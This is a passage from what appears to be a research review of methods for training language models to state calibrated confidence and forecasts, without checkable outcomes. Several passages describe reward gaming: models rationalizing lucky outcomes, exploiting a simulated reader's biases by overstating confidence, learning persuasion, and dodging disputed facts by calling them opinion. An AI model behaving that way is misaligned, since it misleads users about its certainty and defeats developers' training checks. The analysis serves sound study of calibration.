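Asking each question in both directions would help separate the two. A model's probabilities that a bill will pass and that it will not pass should add up to 100%, and a general lean toward "no" would bring the total below that. OpenForecaster 8B became more consistent overall after training, but its errors on this test grew by 37% or 46%, depending on the measure. A lean toward "no" is one possible cause, but the paper doesn't test it.

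Bereket and Leskovec's gene data were skewed in the other direction. Strong effects are rare in nature, but the researchers selected equal numbers of strong and weak ones to keep the experiment simple. If only one gene in twenty had a strong effect in nature, a model calibrated on their data would give a probability of 50% where about 5% was right.

More than 40% of the questions first selected for OpenForecaster contained the answer in their text. Training without removing these leaks made the model worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to find the answer in the text instead of forecasting it. Turtel and colleagues avoided a related problem by showing their model each question only once, in date order, because by a second pass it would have memorized the outcome.

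Training can also reinforce bad reasoning when the forecast turns out to be right. On a yes-or-no question, a poor argument leads to the correct side about half the time, and training then strengthens both the argument and the forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that rewarding single outcomes can teach a model to write reasoning that rationalizes what happened. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) treats a drift toward 0% and 100% as a likely sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests ending training early to prevent it.

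Good calibration doesn't rule this out. Bereket and Leskovec caution that their well-calibrated gene forecasts may not reflect careful reasoning about uncertainty. In their artificial experiment, a table of numbers reached a calibration error of 0.002 without any reasoning.

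## How can commitment be rewarded when no outcome can be checked?

A proper scoring rule compares a probability with an outcome, but many questions people ask assistants never get an outcome. Nobody will find out whether the 2008 financial crisis would have been milder if the American government had rescued Lehman Brothers. Other outcomes, such as sea levels in 2100, will be known far too late to train today's models. For such questions, developers need a substitute for the outcome.

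A model gets its best expected Brier score by stating the average of whatever it is scored against, even if that is a substitute for the real outcome. If the evidence supports 90% but the substitute averages 70%, a perfectly trained model will say 70%.

### The base model's probabilities

Post-training tends to make a model's token probabilities too extreme, so one possible substitute is the probabilities from the base model, which is the model before post-training. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the post-trained model's answer to a question into its base model, then uses the average probability that the base model gives the answer's tokens as the confidence. A second version needs less computation because it doesn't run the base model on each answer. It uses a learned linear formula to estimate the base model's final internal activity from the post-trained model's, then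 passes the estimate through the base model's last layer. Neither version needs an answer key or changes the post-trained model's answers.

The table gives calibration errors for Llama-3.1-8B on four sets of factual questions.

| Questions | Its own token probabilities | Its written confidence | Base model's probabilities | Cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.177 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
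| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.201 | 0.038 | 0.034 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.269 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.360 | 0.296 | 0.313 |

The base model's probabilities almost removed the error on the first two sets, but on the other two the error stayed between 0.21 and 0.32 for all three models tested.

A base model's probability measures how likely a piece of text is, which depends only partly on whether it is true, so a popular misconception can get a high probability. Averaging over tokens can also inflate confidence. If the first token of a name has a probability of 40% and the second, which the first makes almost inevitable, has 99%, the average is about 70%. Confidence can also look too low, because a base model that puts nearly all its probability on one country may split it among "Britain", "the UK" and "the United Kingdom". For forecasts, a base model might also reproduce the caution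 of the people who wrote its training text, but Tan, Yang and colleagues tested only factual questions.

### Agreement among repeated answers

A model that gives the same answer ten times out of ten is presumably surer of it than one that gives it six times. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to teach Google's small Gemma 3 4B to state this consistency as a number. Before training, the model reported near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers.

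Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and turned the number of right answers into a target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. Cacioli's preregistered plan kept only the questions whose most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. This removed 893 questions, including most of those with low targets. The model learned to state high confidence nearly every time. Separation fell from 0.554 to 0.509, about the level of guessing, and accuracy fell by 7.6 points. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

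Cacioli then put the 893 questions back, which was not part of the plan. Separation on new trivia questions rose to 0.774, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. Accuracy fell again, by 7.5 points. The model had also learned to give only two probabilities. It gave 5% to 494 answers, of which 22% were right, and 95% to 498 answers, of which 77% were right, so the two were too extreme by 17 and 18 points. It learned only these two because it had been right either every time or never on 85% of the training questions, and so saw few examples of moderate confidence.

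The experiment counted right answers, which requires an answer key, so it doesn't show that agreement can replace one. Without a key, the target would have to be the share of answers that match the most common one, and a model that made the same mistake ten times would learn to state 95%. Agreement can't correct a hedged forecast either. If a model writes 60% in all ten runs when its evidence supports 90%, the runs agree perfectly, and comparing them won't expose the hedging.

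### Learning from human forecasters

People forecast many events long before the outcome is known, so their forecasts could serve as training targets. *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* introduces the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator, a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast as input. The calibrator outputs a curve showing how plausible each probability from 0 to 1 is. The curve's average is the corrected forecast, and its width measures the calibrator's uncertainty. Training combines the log score on real outcomes with a penalty for curves that don't match the spread of human forecasts. For questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the penalty uses the spread of the price over time instead.

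They trained the calibrator on 7,824 questions and tested it on 1,614 later ones. They also tried leaving out one of the two signals, and distorting the human forecasts. These are the results for forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4:

| Calibrator trained on | Brier score | ECE | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibrator | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Outcomes only | 0.127 | 0.030 | 0.729 |
| Human forecasts only | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.744 |
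| Both | 0.126 | 0.036 | 0.744 |
| Both, with human forecasts pulled halfway to 50% | 0.157 | 0.174 | 0.733 |
| Both, with human forecasts moved 1.5 times as far from 50% | 0.125 | 0.032 | 0.745 |

Human forecasts alone worked as well as outcomes, which is encouraging for questions that resolve years from now. But the improvement is smaller than it looks, because only 17% of the test events happened. A constant forecast of 17% would have scored about 0.14, which is better than Claude's own forecasts and not much worse than the best calibrator.

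A calibrator trained on overly cautious human forecasts learns to be too cautious itself. When the researchers pulled the human forecasts halfway to 50%, the calibration error rose almost fivefold, even though the calibrator was also learning from real outcomes. Separation hardly changed. Moving the human forecasts away from 50% did no harm, but the researchers attribute this to the large share of events that didn't happen.

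The crowd in this experiment forecast well, with a Brier score of 0.061 on the test questions. But Baron and colleagues found that averages of human forecasts are often too close to 50%. Developers could extremize the crowd's forecasts, or push them away from 50%, before training on them, but they need outcomes to choose how far to push. For questions about the distant future, they would have to use the amount that worked on short-term questions and hope that it still fits.

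### Rewarding the effect on a reader

Two papers from 2024 score an answer by what a reader does with it. In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) had a model write ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A second model played a listener and decided whether to accept each answer. The software removed the answer itself from the text, so the listener had to judge by the phrasing. The researchers then used DPO to train the first model on pairs of answers, with the outcomes ranked from best to worst:

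1. The listener accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one.
2. The listener rejects a right answer.
3. The listener accepts a wrong answer.

The training also helped human listeners reject wrong answers. Five people judged answers to questions they couldn't answer themselves. They accepted 17 wrong answers from the trained version of Mistral-7B, compared with 32 from the original, and almost the same number of right answers from each (30 and 31).

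This ranking favors caution, as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues intended. Suppose the three levels are worth 1, 0 and −1 points. An answer with probability p of being right then scores an average of 2p − 1 if it sounds convincing and 1 − p if it sounds doubtful. Sounding convincing scores higher only when p is above two-thirds, so the model should sound doubtful about an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. In tests with the simulated listener, the share of questions Mistral-7B didn't answer rose from 0.8% to 25.3%. On TruthfulQA, its truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

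*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to whole paragraphs. It defines a text as calibrated if readers who rely on it make calibrated forecasts. For example, a clinical note might give a 75% chance that a patient is out of shape and a 25% chance of asthma. A doctor who reads the note can order an asthma test instead of going straight to physical therapy.

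"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B in two steps. First, another model merged many sampled paragraphs on the same topic into one, giving each claim a confidence based on how many of the paragraphs contained it, and Llama learned to imitate these merged paragraphs. Then, in reinforcement learning, a simulated reader used Llama's paragraph to forecast the answer to a related question, and the reward was the log score of that forecast. Human and simulated readers of the resulting paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts than readers of text from a model trained only to be accurate, and their answers were at least as accurate.

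Such training also fits the model to the simulated reader's biases. If that reader treats "90%" as 75%, the model can get a higher reward by overstating its confidence. If the reader takes every claim at face value, the model may need to hedge to bring the reader's forecast down to the right level. A model trained for one kind of reader can therefore mislead another.

Both methods change what developers score but still depend on known answers. If developers rewarded only acceptance, without checking replies against those answers, the model would learn to be persuasive. That would bring back the bias toward confident replies that corrected reward models are meant to remove.

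### Matching words to probabilities

A later method, described in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), leaves the answering model unchanged and rewords its answers. It estimates the model's confidence, for example by how often 20 sampled answers agree in meaning, and corrects the estimate with Platt scaling. It then looks up hedging phrases that convey about that level of confidence, and a language model rewrites the answer using them. Yeh, Dong and colleagues built the list by putting each phrase into a range of statements and having three language models rate how confident the results sounded.

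Using agreement among answers, the method cut the calibration error of the wording by 45% to 59% on average when the researchers fitted and tested the correction on the same kind of questions. It also worked better than asking a model to hedge or giving the rewriting model the corrected confidence without the list of phrases.

The phrases can't be more accurate than the confidence estimates they are based on. If an estimate is pulled toward 50%, the method will turn a justified "almost certainly" into "probably". The Platt scaling also needs answers labeled right or wrong. The three models that rated the phrases also judged the rewritten answers, so the results depend on how well those models represent human readers. Yeh and colleagues checked the models' ratings against a set of human ones.

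### Logical consistency

Consistency needs no outcome, answer key or crowd. If a model gives a 60% chance that the Democrats win an election and a 60% chance that the Republicans do, at least one number is wrong, whoever wins. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turn ten such rules into tests. They measure a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. For an event with probability a and its negation with probability b, the profit is

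−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

The violation is zero whenever a and b add up to 1. A model that gives a bill a 90% chance of passing and a 20% chance of not passing has a violation of 0.02, twice the level that Paleka and colleagues count as a failure. A model gets a perfect score of 0 if it gives both outcomes a 50% chance, or if it hedges with 60% and 40% when the evidence supports 90% and 10%.

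The harder checks catch some of this. A model that says 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks but fails the other three. For example, the chance that two events both happen must equal the chance of the first times the chance of the second given the first, so if those two chances are 50%, the answer for both events must be 25%, not 50%. Giving each of five candidates a 50% chance of winning the same election is also inconsistent. But a model that knows some arithmetic and nothing about the world could still pass all ten checks by treating every basic question as an independent coin toss, with 50% for each event, 25% for both and 75% for at least one.

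Real forecasters that are more consistent also tend to be more accurate. Across the models tested, violations of some checks, including the one for conditional probabilities, had a correlation above 0.9 with the Brier score. But better forecasters may simply be better at both. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to make them consistent, the forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but they didn't improve on other checks or become more accurate.

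Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained a small classifier to read from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. They used no answer key and instead trained the classifier to give a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1. Answering 50% to both passes this negation check, so they added a penalty equal to the square of the smaller probability.

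The second penalty rules out constant 50% answers by pushing the classifier toward certainty. A consistent pair of 70% and 30% gets a penalty of 0.09, while 100% and 0% gets none. Pushing toward certainty makes sense for settled facts, which are already true or false, but it would make an event forecaster badly overconfident. The classifier may also fail to find the model's knowledge. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) found that such methods can pick up other prominent features of the text instead.

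### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

Developers could also train a model on questions with known answers and hope that its calibration carries over to questions without them. Researchers can't test this directly, because measuring calibration requires answers. They can only test whether calibration carries over from one kind of checkable question to another.

Calibration learned on one kind of task often carries over to others, but incompletely. The RLCR model was better calibrated than its base model on new tasks but still overconfident. Cacioli's model separated right from wrong answers much worse on MMLU (0.616) than on trivia (0.774). The model that Band and colleagues trained on trivia did better, with well-calibrated answers to science questions and fairly well-calibrated claims in biographies.

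The biographies come closest to what people ask assistants for, but the researchers removed subjective claims before scoring. This may matter because a model could learn to be careful only about claims that can be checked, and to sound certain about the rest. In one printed example, about the racing car designer Rory Byrne, the model gave 75% confidence that he had been a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari and McLaren, and 50% that he had designed cars for certain other teams. But it was "certain" that he had a profound impact on the sport, a claim so vague that it could hardly be marked wrong.

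Methods that don't use an answer key may transfer to new questions with little change in error, but their error can still be higher than that of methods that do. Tan, Yang and colleagues compared the version of BaseCal that takes less compute with temperature scaling, which uses an answer key to fit one number that makes all probabilities more or less extreme. When they moved each method to a new set of questions, BaseCal's average error stayed about the same, while that of temperature scaling rose by 0.089. But temperature scaling had started with a much lower error. For Llama-3.1-8B, the published averages imply that its error after the move was between 0.15 and 0.18, still below BaseCal's 0.20.

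A correction can also make forecasts worse. The Beta-Bernoulli calibrator paper applied ordinary Platt scaling to Qwen3-32B's forecasts on Kalshi, a market not used for fitting, and the calibration error rose from 0.097 to 0.148. The paper's own calibrator lowered it to 0.059. Yeh and colleagues found that corrections transfer well when the model errs in the same direction on both sets of questions. That requirement is a serious problem for anyone trying to reduce hedging, because models are usually overconfident about trivia. A correction learned on trivia would pull probabilities toward fifty percent, but the AIA Forecaster's event forecasts needed to be moved away from it.

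A closer test would use questions that took years to resolve but now have answers. Researchers could take a model whose training text ends in 2020, train it to forecast events a few weeks ahead, and then ask about events from 2025. For a future test, Paleka and colleagues have prepared 3,000 consistency checks on questions that resolve by 2028.

### Disputes about values

Some questions have no checkable outcome because nobody knows the answer, and others because the dispute isn't only about facts. Whether the death penalty deters murder is a hard question of fact, and an assistant that knows the research can estimate how likely a deterrent effect is. Whether the death penalty is just also depends on how one weighs retribution against the risk of executing an innocent person. Giving a claim a probability requires saying what would make it true, and people who disagree about justice often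 disagree about that too.

Declining to give a number may be the right response to a question like this. Answering 50% wouldn't be neutral, because it would present a moral disagreement as an even chance about a fact. Some philosophers assign probabilities to moral claims, but nobody could score those probabilities. The assistant can still commit on the factual parts, such as the chance that the penalty deters crime, the likely rate of wrongful convictions, or the share of the public that supports the penalty.

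Most of the signals that could replace a checked outcome would still produce a number. If 65% of people approve of a practice, a model trained to match human opinion might report a 65% chance that the practice is just. Consistency checks would accept any coherent moral view, including an extreme one.

Rewarding a model for declining to answer gives it another way to hedge. If declining is never penalized on controversial topics, the model can avoid disputed facts by treating them as matters of opinion. Whether vaccines cause autism is politically contentious, but there is strong evidence that they don't, and an assistant that declines to say so is withholding a well-supported answer. Developers would have to identify the factual parts of a contested question before training and reward declining only on the other parts.
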